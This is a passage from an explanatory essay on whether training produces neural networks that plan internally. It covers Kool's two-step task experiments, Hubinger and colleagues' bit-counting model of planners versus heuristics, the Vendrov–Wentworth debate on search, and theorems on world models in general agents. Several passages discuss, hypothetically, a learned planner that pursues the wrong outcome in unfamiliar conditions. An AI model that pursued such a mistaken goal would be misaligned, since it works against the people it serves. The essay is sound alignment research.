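Kool and colleagues simulated players with a wide range of learning speeds and degrees of randomness in their choices. Planning earned them essentially nothing extra. The researchers identified five reasons:

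- The aliens' chances of paying out were too similar for the choice to matter much.
- Those chances changed so slowly that habit could keep up.
- Rare flights took planners to the planet they had not chosen.
- Having two aliens on each planet made it likely that both planets offered a reasonable option.
- A single win or loss revealed little about an alien's current chance of paying out.

The rare flights and the uninformative wins and losses are forms of lasting randomness. The drifting payout chances are a mild case of changed rules, and their effect depended on how fast they drifted. Planning gained most when they drifted at four to eight times the original rate, depending on the range of the chances. Its advantage shrank at still higher rates, presumably because the chances changed too fast to learn and so were effectively random.

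Correcting all five features together strengthened the relation between planning and reward by a factor of about 230, though correcting any one alone made little difference. In the resulting game, each spaceship always reached the same planet, and each planet had a single alien that gave a varying number of points.

Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people to play one of the two games for 125 rounds and analysed data from 381 of them. They estimated how much each person relied on planning, from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning). The median was 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the new one. The correlation between planning and reward was 0.10 in the original game, too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.55 in the new one. They estimated that moving from pure habit to pure planning would raise the average reward from 0.58 to 1.25 points per round in the new game but barely change it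 in the original.

People seem to have planned more when it improved their results. Kool and colleagues caution that other features of the new game, such as its fully predictable flights or the possibility of losing points, might have encouraged planning directly.

### Obstacles in novel research

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) applies the argument to AI systems capable of large-scale research, such as finding a cure for cancer. People can describe the outcome they want but not the steps that lead to it, and very few of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. The obstacles are also new and varied, and there could be arbitrarily many of them, so a system can't have memorized a strategy for each and must be able to work out strategies as it goes.

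One version of their argument is that planning at run time takes less computation, because preparing for every possible obstacle means working out many strategies that the system will never use. In the warehouse, preparing in advance would take 1,048,576 searches, whereas a robot that searches once every morning would run only about 18,000 in fifty years. But this advantage depends on the same instances rarely recurring. A thousand such robots would run about 18 million searches in that time, so computing each route once and storing it would take less work. Research fits the argument better than warehouse deliveries do, because a problem that someone has solved usually doesn't need solving again.

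The other version is about generalization. If nobody can list the obstacles in advance, stored strategies may fail when a new kind appears. A system that stores its target outcome can at least search for another way to reach it.

Some research obstacles resemble unforeseen layouts. If an instrument breaks or a data set is too large for the computer's memory, the problem is obvious as soon as it arises, and a system that understands its equipment can plan around it. Both versions fit obstacles of this kind best.

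Often, however, the obstacle is that nobody knows what will happen in an experiment. A planner can't find out by searching harder, because its world model lacks the necessary fact. Much like a robot under new rules, it has to improve its model before it can rely on its plans, even though the laws of nature haven't changed. Gillen and Barnett accept this, and argue that the system would have to learn new facts and skills as it worked, mostly without a human directing what it learned. They point out that scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. Their argument therefore relies on learning at run time as well as planning.

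Gillen and Barnett say less about lasting randomness, though they observe that discoveries made during research change its later course. If each stage of a project has an 80% chance of going as expected, a 20-stage plan has only about a 1% chance of going entirely as expected. Such unpredictability seems to favour short plans and frequent revision, guided by a sense of which directions are promising. Much of that sense could consist of learned heuristics.

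Their conclusion is also about behaviour. They expect a system that can do this kind of research to act as if it were pursuing an outcome and to keep finding ways around new obstacles. They make no detailed claim about the machinery, which they expect to be "a mess". A combination of search, stored skills and rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect such a system to solve problems at run time, but a weaker reason to expect it to contain a distinct planner with a single search criterion.

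## Dividing the work between training and run time

The third step of the argument is that a training run of a given length can adjust a network's responses only so much. If the warehouse robot will meet ten different layouts, training can tune its response to each one a lot, but if it will meet a million, each response gets very little tuning. Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model that compares tuning the responses with building a planner, with both measured in bits of optimization power.

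### Optimization power

The measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is the number of halvings, in bits, needed to reduce the number of possible outcomes to the number at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good and halving eight twice gives two.

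Suppose a route through the warehouse consists of 20 left-or-right choices. There are 2^20 routes, about a million, and 1,024 of them get the parcel to the bay on time. Narrowing the million down to those 1,024 takes 10 bits, and finding the single fastest route takes 20. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that every level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by storing a good route in the network, or the network can supply them at run time by comparing routes.

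Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their optimizing once, when they wrote the program, but the program had to search again in every game.

Bits measure how small a target is, but not how much work it took to hit. Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues assume that the bits supplied by training are roughly proportional to the number of training steps. A commenter on their post asked how many times gradient descent halves the search space. Another suggested taking the fraction of all parameter settings with a loss at least as low as the trained network's, and counting the halvings needed to reach that fraction. This definition is reasonable, but the fraction would be very hard to calculate for a large network, and each training step doesn't necessarily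 add the same number of bits.

### The model

The model has four quantities:

- P is the optimization power available in training, in bits.
- N is the number of instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- x is the number of bits that a learned planner contributes at run time to each instance.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to build a planner that can contribute x.

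After building the planner, training has P − f(x) bits left for tuning heuristics. Because no two instances share a policy, it has to divide these bits among all N. The planner works only on the instance it currently faces, so its x bits are not divided. Each instance therefore receives a total of

(P − f(x))/N + x

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that maximizes this total without using more than P. They present this as maximizing the worst performance on any instance, and say the same argument works for average performance.

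Raising x slightly adds the same amount to every instance. It costs f′(x) training bits for each extra run-time bit, where f′(x) is the slope of f. Spent on tuning, those training bits would have given each instance f′(x)/N. A stronger planner is therefore worth building as long as f′(x) is less than N. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the same result:

1 − f′(x)/N = 0, so f′(x) = N

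This is a maximum if each further run-time bit requires giving up more training bits than the one before. With ten instances, training should stop improving the planner once another run-time bit requires giving up ten training bits, and with a thousand instances, once it requires giving up a thousand.

The condition identifies the best planner, but having no planner might still be better. A network may need a lot of machinery before its search contributes anything, so we also have to compare the total with the best planner to the total with no planner.

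### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. As an illustration, suppose P is 10,000 bits and training any planner takes f(x) = 2,500 + x² bits. Even a planner that does nothing useful yet takes 2,500 bits, which a network without a planner doesn't need. The best planner is the one where the slope of f, 2x, equals N. It therefore has x = N/2, as long as f(N/2) is no more than P.

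| Instances | Best x | Cost of the planner | Tuning per instance | Total with a planner | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2,525 | 747.5 | 752.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | about 87 | 10,000 | 0 | about 87 | 10 |

With 1,000 instances, the condition gives x = 500, but that planner would take 252,500 bits, which is more than the budget. Training does best by using its whole budget on the planner, which gives x = √7,500, or about 87. Eighty-seven bits are enough to pick out one option in about 10^26, compared with one in about a thousand for 10 bits.

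The point where the two approaches tie has a simple formula. Write F for the fixed cost and c for the coefficient of x², so that f(x) = F + cx². The best x is then N/(2c), and the total with a planner is

(P − F)/N + N/(4c)

Without a planner, the total is P/N. The planner wins when N/(4c) is greater than F/N, which means that the break-even number of instances is

N = 2√(Fc)

With F = 2,500 and c = 1, this is 100.

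P does not appear in the formula, so longer training does not lower the break-even number of instances, though it allows a stronger planner beyond that point. The formula holds only if P is large enough for the best planner at break-even, which takes 2F bits, or 5,000 here. If P were only 4,000, x could not exceed about 39, and the break-even point would rise slightly, to about 103. If P were below 2,500, training could not produce a planner.

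Hubinger and colleagues conclude that as N grows, the tuning per instance approaches zero and the planner's contribution dominates. They compare this with evolution, which had to spread its optimization power over a huge range of situations. They argue that the policies evolution tuned directly, such as those of plants, had to stay very simple, while animals with nervous systems could behave in more complex ways by doing some of the optimizing themselves.

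### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Simple rules solve tic-tac-toe, so a model can learn to play it without a planner. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that doing all the optimization during training does not scale to chess, Go and shogi, and they cite AlphaZero's hand-written search as evidence. They also suggest that a standard DQN with a reasonable limit on its computation would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

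Tic-tac-toe has up to 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements of noughts, crosses and blanks, far more than the thousand instances in the example. Playing it doesn't require a planner, because rules such as "complete your own line if you can" each cover many positions. N must therefore be the number of different policies, and the number of different positions can be a very poor estimate of it.

A commenter on the post thought heuristics might also be enough for chess, given a large enough network and enough training. One author replied that AlphaZero without its search seemed to play at about the level of an International Master, which is very good but not superhuman. The author also suspected that the network was already doing some search internally.

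Another commenter proposed a game for which heuristics seem useless. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string of text, adds an A or a B, and replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a code that changes unpredictably with any change to the text. The player does this ten times and wins if the final code begins with a 1. A stored rule would presumably win about half the time. A player that can calculate the codes in advance would find a winning sequence after trying about two, on average. The first commenter accepted the example but limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, and admitted having no definition of "realistic". Much of the disagreement is about how far real tasks have patterns that a network can store.

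### Instances that share structure

In the model, tuning for one instance doesn't help with any other. In practice, a robot that learns not to clip corners in one layout can use that skill in all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly points out that training a larger language model takes a lot of computation but improves the answers to all future queries, whereas extra computation at run time helps with only one.

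*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this kind of learning amortized optimization, after the practice of spreading a cost over many uses. The more often a network uses a stored skill, the less training the skill requires per use. A commenter on the post by Hubinger and colleagues drew the same conclusion from GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with a single prediction policy. More tasks can then make shared training more worthwhile, the opposite of what the post's model predicts.

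A small amount of transfer can change the result. Suppose a fraction s of the tuning for any instance helps every instance equally. The model then behaves as if the number of instances were

N/(1 + s(N − 1))

If s is 1%, a thousand instances count as only 91, which is below the break-even point of 100. Even with unlimited instances, the effective number never exceeds 100, so a planner would never be the better option in this example. If s is 0.1%, a thousand instances count as about 500, and the planner is clearly better.

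*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides evidence of substantial transfer. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Going from an 8 × 8 board to a 9 × 9 board multiplies the possible arrangements of black, white and empty cells by 3^17, or about 129 million, but the training computation required for perfect play rose only about sevenfold with each increase in board size. A small hand-written search helped the networks, but they must also have learned a great deal that carried over between positions.

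It is also unclear what counts as one instance. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that an environment might have a few broad categories with many similar cases in each. If a robot works in ten buildings and each has a thousand similar mornings, N could be 10 or 10,000. The two values fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so we can't use the model to make a prediction until we know how much the mornings in one building have in common.

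Unequal frequencies also reduce the effective N, because training for average performance can concentrate on the common layouts.

All of this favours heuristics, but shared structure also makes a planner possible. One route search works in every warehouse because every warehouse consists of aisles and junctions. In the model, the planner benefits fully from this shared structure and heuristics don't benefit at all.

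### The cost of building the planner

Hubinger and colleagues assume that f does not depend on N, reasoning that optimization is a general procedure that works much the same way everywhere. A commenter called this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer. Practical search relies on knowledge of the particular problem. For example, finding the longest path through a general network is hard, but it is easy if the links are one-way and form no loops. A planner can exploit this only if training has built in a suitable method.

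The same commenter pointed out that search generalizes well only when the planner can accurately identify its options, predict their consequences and judge how good those consequences are. In more varied environments, the planner may need a larger world model, which would take more computing resources.

One author agreed that f would vary, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need, and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer. The commenter had the opposite intuition, and neither gave measurements.

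If f rises with N, a planner needs more instances before it is worthwhile. Suppose each instance adds 10 bits to f in the example, making it 2,500 + 10N. The break-even point then rises from 100 instances to about 122. The planner also stops being worthwhile at about 731 instances, because f has used up most of the budget. If f grows this way, extra diversity helps a planner only within a certain range. If f instead levels off once the world model covers the main features of the environment, the planner keeps its advantage.

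### Whether the bits add up

Another assumption of the model is that a bit from training is worth the same as a bit from run time, so the two can be added. This can be true. Suppose one route in a million is good enough, and training improves the robot's suggestions until one in 256 is. Training has then supplied about 12 of the roughly 20 bits needed. The robot can supply the remaining 8 by trying about 256 suggestions, if it can recognize a good one.

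But a planner may waste search ruling out routes that the heuristics would never have suggested. With 100 instances, the planner in the example ties with heuristics alone because it combines 50 bits of tuning with 50 bits of search. If 10 of those bits overlap, the total falls to 90 and heuristics alone do better.

Training can also make search more productive. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that attempt each question several times and succeed if any answer is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. How much extra attempts help therefore depends on what training has already achieved. Ten attempts raise the chance of success from 0.1% to about 1% for a weak model, from 10% to 65% for a better one, and from 90%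 to almost 100% for a strong one.

They fitted their formulas to 106 versions of small language models and found that if a model will make many attempts, developers should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual rule recommends. One formula added a separate term for the number of attempts, while the other let the benefit of extra attempts depend on the quality of training. Both led to the same general advice, so simple addition may give the right general advice even when it is wrong in detail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analysed a solvable mathematical model and found that training can increase the benefit of extra attempts at run time. While this effect lasts, the best division of a fixed budget puts more into training than a calculation that ignores the effect would suggest.

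This interaction favours planners guided by trained heuristics. Conjecture expects, with great uncertainty, advanced AI to combine planning with such heuristics and to rely mostly on stored skills.

Jones found that in Hex on a 9 × 9 board, ten times as much training computation could replace about fifteen times as much run-time computation with no loss of playing strength. This surprised him at first, because he had expected run-time search to need much less computation than training. He attributed the result to run-time search having to optimize for only one case, while training has to optimize for the whole distribution. The model divides training's contribution by N for the same reason. However, Jones wrote the search himself, so training did not have to use f(x) to create it.

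The Hex result also casts doubt on the assumption that P is proportional to the number of training steps. The exchange rate held over repeated tenfold increases in training. If the bits do add, each one must supply roughly the same number of bits, so P grows much more slowly than the amount of training. This would hardly affect the break-even point, but it would limit how strong a planner training could produce.

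### Limits at run time

Hubinger and colleagues note that x is limited by the computation a network has available when it runs. This limit matters a lot if the search is inefficient. A planner that draws plans at random and keeps the best needs about 2^x draws to contribute x bits, so 20 bits would take about a million draws, and the 87 bits in the example about 10^26. To reach 87 bits, a planner would have to rule out large groups of plans at once.

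Suppose a planner can contribute at most X bits, where X is less than the amount that would be best without a limit. The break-even number of instances is then F/X + cX. In the example, a limit of 20 bits raises this number from 100 to 145, and a limit of 5 bits raises it to 505. With 1,000 instances and a limit of 20 bits, using a planner is still better than not using one, but its total falls from about 87 bits to 27.

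In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, which generally favoured heuristics. Roberts and colleagues expect models designed for difficult research problems to make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. More run-time computation raises the limit on x, though a network's design can also restrict how much search it does internally.

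### Restricting the tasks

If diverse environments favour planners, developers might avoid producing them by training each network on a narrow task. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together do the work of a single general system. They hope this could remain competitive with other approaches.

Suppose developers in the example split the 1,000 instances among 20 services, each with 50 instances and its own 10,000 bits of training. Heuristics would give each instance 200 bits, compared with 162.5 for the best planner, so training would not favor a planner. But if the services' combined 200,000 bits went to training a single network, the result could be a planner that contributes about 444 bits to every instance, more than twice what the services achieve. With a run-time limit of 20 bits, the single network's total would be only about 217 bits per instance,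 and developers would give up much less by choosing the services. Whether restriction is competitive therefore depends heavily on how much search a network can do at run time.

A service with a narrow purpose can still face a diverse environment. A robot that only finds routes through a warehouse could face about a million layouts if each of twenty aisles can be open or blocked. Developers would have to restrict the variety of layouts as well as the robot's purpose, which would make it less useful.

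## Whether training would find a planner

Training might never produce a planner, even if one could outscore every set of heuristics. In their bit-counting model, Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the best mix of planning and tuning, but gradient descent only takes small steps from a random starting point. The result therefore depends on which kinds of program training favours and can reach, as well as on how they score.

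### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect planners even when the instances don't vary at all. Suppose a network has to find its way through the same very long maze every time. It could store the route, or a general path-finding procedure to run on the maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions that each offer a left or a right, the route takes 10,000 bits to store. A path-finding program of 300 characters, at 8 bits per character, takes 2,400 bits however long the maze is. These figures are illustrative, since a network doesn't store its program as text. But if training favours short descriptions, training on a single maze might produce a procedure that solves every maze.

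In this sense a planner is a compressed version of the policy it carries out. Compression works best on tasks with many different details and a common structure, such as chess. It doesn't help a network memorize random labels, which have no structure to exploit.

Hubinger and colleagues expect almost every training procedure to favour simple solutions to some degree. Developers may penalize large parameters or share parameters between parts of a network, and there is evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A small network also has to compress its policy to do well. A larger network has less need to do this but can represent more kinds of planner, so it isn't obvious whether increasing a network's size makes a planner more or less likely.

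There is also a counting argument from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. When a policy needs fewer parameters, more of the network's parameters can take any value, so more networks implement that policy. Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters with two possible values each. If a planner fixes 600 of them and one particular set of heuristics fixes 900, then 2^400 networks implement the planner and 2^100 implement those heuristics. A randomly chosen network is therefore 2^300 times as likely to implement the planner as those heuristics.

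That comparison covers only one set of heuristics, though. Many different sets might do equally well, and together they could occupy more of the parameter space than the planner. Gradient descent also doesn't choose parameters at random.

### Vendrov's objection

Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the compression argument uses the wrong kind of simplicity. A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but sorting a list of ten items takes it about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

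Human programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. A neural network's design fixes the amount of computation in advance. Vendrov imagines a network that can run at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best results within these limits. If the network uses computation to compare plans, it can't use that computation for a better policy.

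The network can do 5 billion multiplications and additions in total. If scoring one plan took 5 million of them, scoring 1,000 plans would leave no computation for anything else. Picking the best of 1,000 plans provides about 10 bits of optimization power, and the same computation could instead run a very elaborate set of heuristics.

Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough to make up for this disadvantage, if it favours them at all. He thinks it favours functions with a small norm, which roughly means small parameters, and such functions needn't have short descriptions. He answers a version of the counting argument with the example of a network that consists of a single square matrix. Each of the simpler behaviours, which lose information about the input, takes up more parameter space than any one of the others. But the others are so much more numerous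 that a random matrix almost certainly has one of them.

Humans are the usual example of planners produced by an outside process, but Vendrov thinks they are a poor guide to trained networks. Evolution had to compress the instructions for a brain to fit them into a genome, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly. Hubinger and colleagues had already pointed out this difference, and they also expected that penalizing the time a network takes would favour heuristics. They conjectured that the smallest possible circuit for a task is never a planner. So they and Vendrov agree about the direction of each pressure but disagree about which is stronger.

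Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. Heuristics have no shortcuts to exploit there, so a search wastes little or no computation, and a preference for simple programs could be enough to make training favor search. This exception matters a lot here because planning helps most in such domains. A warehouse where the best route depends on how twenty aisles combine, for example, is close to a randomized maze. His objection is stronger for tasks such as writing ordinary prose, which are full of patterns that a network can store.

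He also limits the claim to search. Training might still produce a system that represents a desired outcome and keeps correcting towards it, as a thermostat does with temperature. Such a system could have the wrong target even if it never compares plans.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied that Vendrov had pictured an unusually wasteful search, which generates whole plans and scores each one. People rarely plan like that. Someone planning a trip to the shops might first look for a free hour, then choose a shop near where they will be at that time, and leave the exact route until later. Each decision rules out a huge number of complete plans without the person having to consider them.

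One general way to do this is problem relaxation. The planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its search on the full problem. Suppose the warehouse robot moves on a square grid and the bay is 20 squares due east. The relaxed problem leaves out the pallets, so the distance from any square to the bay is easy to calculate.

| Method | What it has to examine on an open floor |
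|---|---|
| Try every sequence of 20 moves | About 1.1 trillion sequences |
| Spread out evenly from the robot until it reaches the bay | Up to 841 squares |
| Extend the route that looks shortest, using the relaxed distance | 21 squares |

The last method is A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. It has to examine more squares if pallets block the direct line, and in a maze full of dead ends the relaxed distance may save little computation, but A* still takes far less than listing every plan. Training also doesn't need to supply a separate heuristic for each destination, since the robot can compute the relaxed distance to any square while it runs.

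Wentworth's other argument is that search problems contain smaller search problems. To deliver a parcel from the upper floor, the robot has to get to the shelf, then to the lift, then to the bay. A route finder that accepts any start and destination can handle all three legs, while one with the bay built in as its only destination could handle only the last. If training favours compact programs, it should therefore favour what Wentworth calls general-purpose search, which takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan for it. Some other part of the network then supplies the ranking measure as an input, and the measure may change from one subproblem to the next.

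A network can also reuse heuristics about its environment when the goal changes. For example, knowing that the lift is slow helps with every delivery between floors, whatever the parcel or destination.

This is a good answer to the claim that search takes too much computation. It doesn't establish that training strongly favours compact programs, which Wentworth assumes and Vendrov doubts. A* also does little about the limit on serial steps, because although it examines far fewer squares, it still extends a route of 20 moves one square at a time.

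### What counts as search

Much of the disagreement turned out to be about what "search" means. After the exchange, Vendrov added a note to his post saying that he meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He treats this as a matter of degree, with A* near one end and the thermostat at the other. People solving a problem might directly evaluate a few dozen possibilities, which he calls "not very search-like". Wentworth counts the same behaviour as a central case of search, because it produces plans for a very wide range of goals.

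Gauss–Jordan elimination, a procedure for solving systems of linear equations, shows the difference between the two definitions more clearly. It works for any such system and calculates the solution without trying any candidates. Vendrov would find it strange to call this a search, but thought Wentworth's definition would include it. Another commenter complained that the definition seemed to cover every way of solving a problem, even looking up the answer in a table. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

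So Vendrov could be right that training rarely produces networks that score thousands of plans, and Wentworth could also be right that it produces networks that can work out a plan for almost any goal. The danger is a system that finds its way to the wrong outcome in conditions it has never met. General-purpose search would be enough to create this danger, even if it examined very few candidates. Vendrov suspects that, for a given level of ability, a system that compares many candidates is more likely to go badly wrong in new conditions.

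The looser definition makes a planner harder to recognize. *Searching for Search* (Conjecture, 2022) points out that a network might search over constraints or threats instead of complete plans. A researcher who looked inside such a network for a list of candidate plans would find none.

### Serial steps, memory and written reasoning

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Within one pass, no layer can send information back to itself. *Searching for Search* concludes that this sets a hard limit on how many steps a search can take before the model produces the next token.

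The compression argument is weaker if a network needs a separate copy of a routine in every layer that uses it. Suppose one step of path-finding takes 2,000 bits to describe. A program that loops needs only one copy, but a network that takes one step per layer for 20 layers needs 20 copies, or 40,000 bits. That is four times as many bits as the stored route through the maze of 10,000 junctions, and the network would still search only 20 moves ahead.

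Memory removes part of the difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a computation, which favours planners. With a recurrent network, the warehouse robot could continue a search it began in the aisle while it waits for a lift.

Language models get a similar benefit from writing out their reasoning. The model produces each token by passing all the text so far through the same layers. If each pass allows 50 serial steps, 2,000 tokens of reasoning allow 100,000 steps. The model can reuse one copy of a routine in every pass and use the text as memory. It could write down a plan, look for a flaw in it, and try another.

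Vendrov wrote in 2022, before developers began to train reasoning models, which produce long reasoning before they answer. His premise that computation is fixed holds for each forward pass of these models, but not for the whole answer. Reinforcement learning can lengthen the reasoning if longer reasoning earns more reward, so training partly determines how much computation the model uses. A search no longer has to displace other processing in the same pass.

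Extra steps don't resolve his doubt about short programs, because they make search feasible without making training favour it. The model could also use extra steps to apply more heuristics in sequence. If developers penalize long answers to save money, they bring back the time penalty that favours heuristics.

The gains Roberts and colleagues found from repeated attempts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because independent attempts don't lengthen any one chain of steps and the network itself doesn't have to compare the results. Similarly, a written comparison of two plans shows search only if it affects which plan the model follows.

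If a model searches by writing out text, the search is spread across many passes, and its criterion may lie partly in the text and partly in the parameters. The model and its text together can do what a planner does, but whether this counts as a planner inside the network is partly a matter of definition.

### Reaching a planner in small steps

Gradient descent also needs a path to the planner. Hubinger and colleagues call a program reachable if training can get to it through changes that mostly improve the score. Search is complicated enough that a network may gain nothing from it until much of the machinery is in place, including a world model that makes at least some accurate predictions and a procedure for comparing them.

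Suppose a planner has three parts: a world model, a score and a way of choosing the best plan. Suppose also that their qualities, a, b and c, each range from 0 to 1, and that planning improves deliveries in proportion to the product abc. Improving the world model slightly then raises performance at the rate bc. If all three parts start at 0.01, this rate is 0.0001, and nearly all the changes made in training will go to heuristics that improve performance sooner. If the score and the choosing procedure have already reached 0.8, the rate is 0.64.

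Training is therefore more likely to find a planner if the planner's parts are useful before they work together. Some clearly are. A robot that predicts which aisles will be busy can use the prediction in a simple rule, and a value estimate can help it pick its next move without looking ahead. Adding one move of lookahead might then improve on the value estimate a little, and a second move a little more. TreeQN's gains from deeper trees on the box-pushing puzzle are consistent with this, but TreeQN starts with a tree, so training didn't have to develop a small one from nothing.

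Hubinger and colleagues suggest that parts of a planner could also come from learning to predict people. People often plan, so a network that has to predict what they do may need some machinery for reasoning about plans, which it could then reuse to make plans of its own. This would apply particularly to language models, since people wrote most of the text they learn from.

Good heuristics can also keep training from finding a planner. If the robot already delivers 95% of its parcels by rule, planning can add at most the other 5%, so training has little to gain from it. This seems less likely to be an obstacle in a warehouse where the layout is new every morning, because heuristics leave more room for improvement there.

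None of this shows how often training produces a planner, and the product formula only illustrates the difficulty. However, there are now mathematical results for one of the parts.

### What researchers have proved about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of tasks must have learned how its environment behaves (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). Researchers use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

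They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the exact state. It receives a goal as an input, and always takes the same action given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the lift and then reaching the bay, or a choice between several such sequences.
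- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. Researchers call a limit of this kind a regret bound, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can observe what the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability. For n greater than 1, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

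For a transition with a true probability of 0.8, the limits are:

| Maximum number of sub-goals, n | Failure rate δ = 10% | Failure rate δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Longer goals matter much more here than a lower failure rate. An agent that can complete very long tasks must have an accurate world model, even if it often falls short.

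In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a warehouse door opens on 80% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot's goal is to push it ten times and bet correctly on whether it will open at most r times or more than r times. The robot places its bet with its first action, left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".

If r is 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance of coming true, so a perfect agent goes right. If r is 8, "at most 8" has a 62% chance, so it goes left. An observer can infer from this switch between 7 and 8 that the door opens on roughly 80% of pushes, without asking the robot for a probability. With more pushes, the estimate is more precise.

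An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but only where the two bets have fairly similar chances. With a failure rate of 50%, the robot could wrongly go right at r = 8, since that bet's 38% chance is more than half of the other's 62%, but not at r = 9, where the chances are 11% and 89%.

A regret bound on every goal is a strong assumption, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that violated it, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent failed completely on some goals, the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but real environments have far more than 20 states.

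They also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents with only immediate goals. To make an outcome as likely as possible on the next step, such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely the outcome is, so nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from its choices.

### Partial observation, randomness and memory

Real agents rarely observe their whole environment, and many choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin on every bet and meet the bound without knowing anything about the door.

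His limit on the error is looser. With 101 sub-goals, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 0.8, the limit is about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for an agent that doesn't randomize. He also proved a version for agents that don't randomize that needs far fewer goals, and simpler ones, because each goal is a choice between two sequences.

The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states, and that an agent with unlimited time can achieve them by moving at random after its first choice. The agent needs to know which bet is better, but not where it is or even whether it has succeeded. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need the true probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

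Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats partial observation differently. His agent bets on what it will observe after a fixed sequence of actions. His theorems show that the agent needs memory to keep its average shortfall within a limit, even if it does badly on some bets.

For example, suppose the robot is at a junction that always looks the same. The aisle ahead is clear 20% of the time if the robot passed a cleaning crew earlier, and 80% of the time if it didn't. A robot that remembers whether it passed the crew can bet correctly 80% of the time. If both cases are equally common, a robot that doesn't remember is right only half the time, a shortfall of 37.5% from the best possible. A robot with a smaller shortfall must keep some record of what it passed.

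Nayebi also found limits on what such bets reveal. A bet on whether the aisle is clear shows only whether the agent's choices favour "clear" or "blocked". To recover the probability, an observer must offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must track a difference that its tasks never test.

That limit matters because a general agent is rarely equally good at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) states its guarantees for particular transitions. If a robot is very reliable with doors but very bad with lifts, it would have to know how doors behave, but we might learn little about lifts from its choices.

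### Why a world model is not yet a planner

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model exists in the sense that an outside observer can calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices. To do this, the observer may have to give the agent thousands of goals and combine its choices, a calculation the agent itself never does.

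In principle, a robot could act from an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. It would meet the regret bound, so by the theorem an observer could recover the door's 80% from the table. But the robot would only look up answers, without ever predicting what a push will do or comparing two routes. Although a table of that size is absurd in practice, the theorem applies to this robot just as it does to a planner.

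The robot that Cifuentes describes is no closer to being a planner. After one well-informed choice, it wanders until it has pushed the door often enough. To do this, it needs knowledge of the door and some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to plan how to reach any place.

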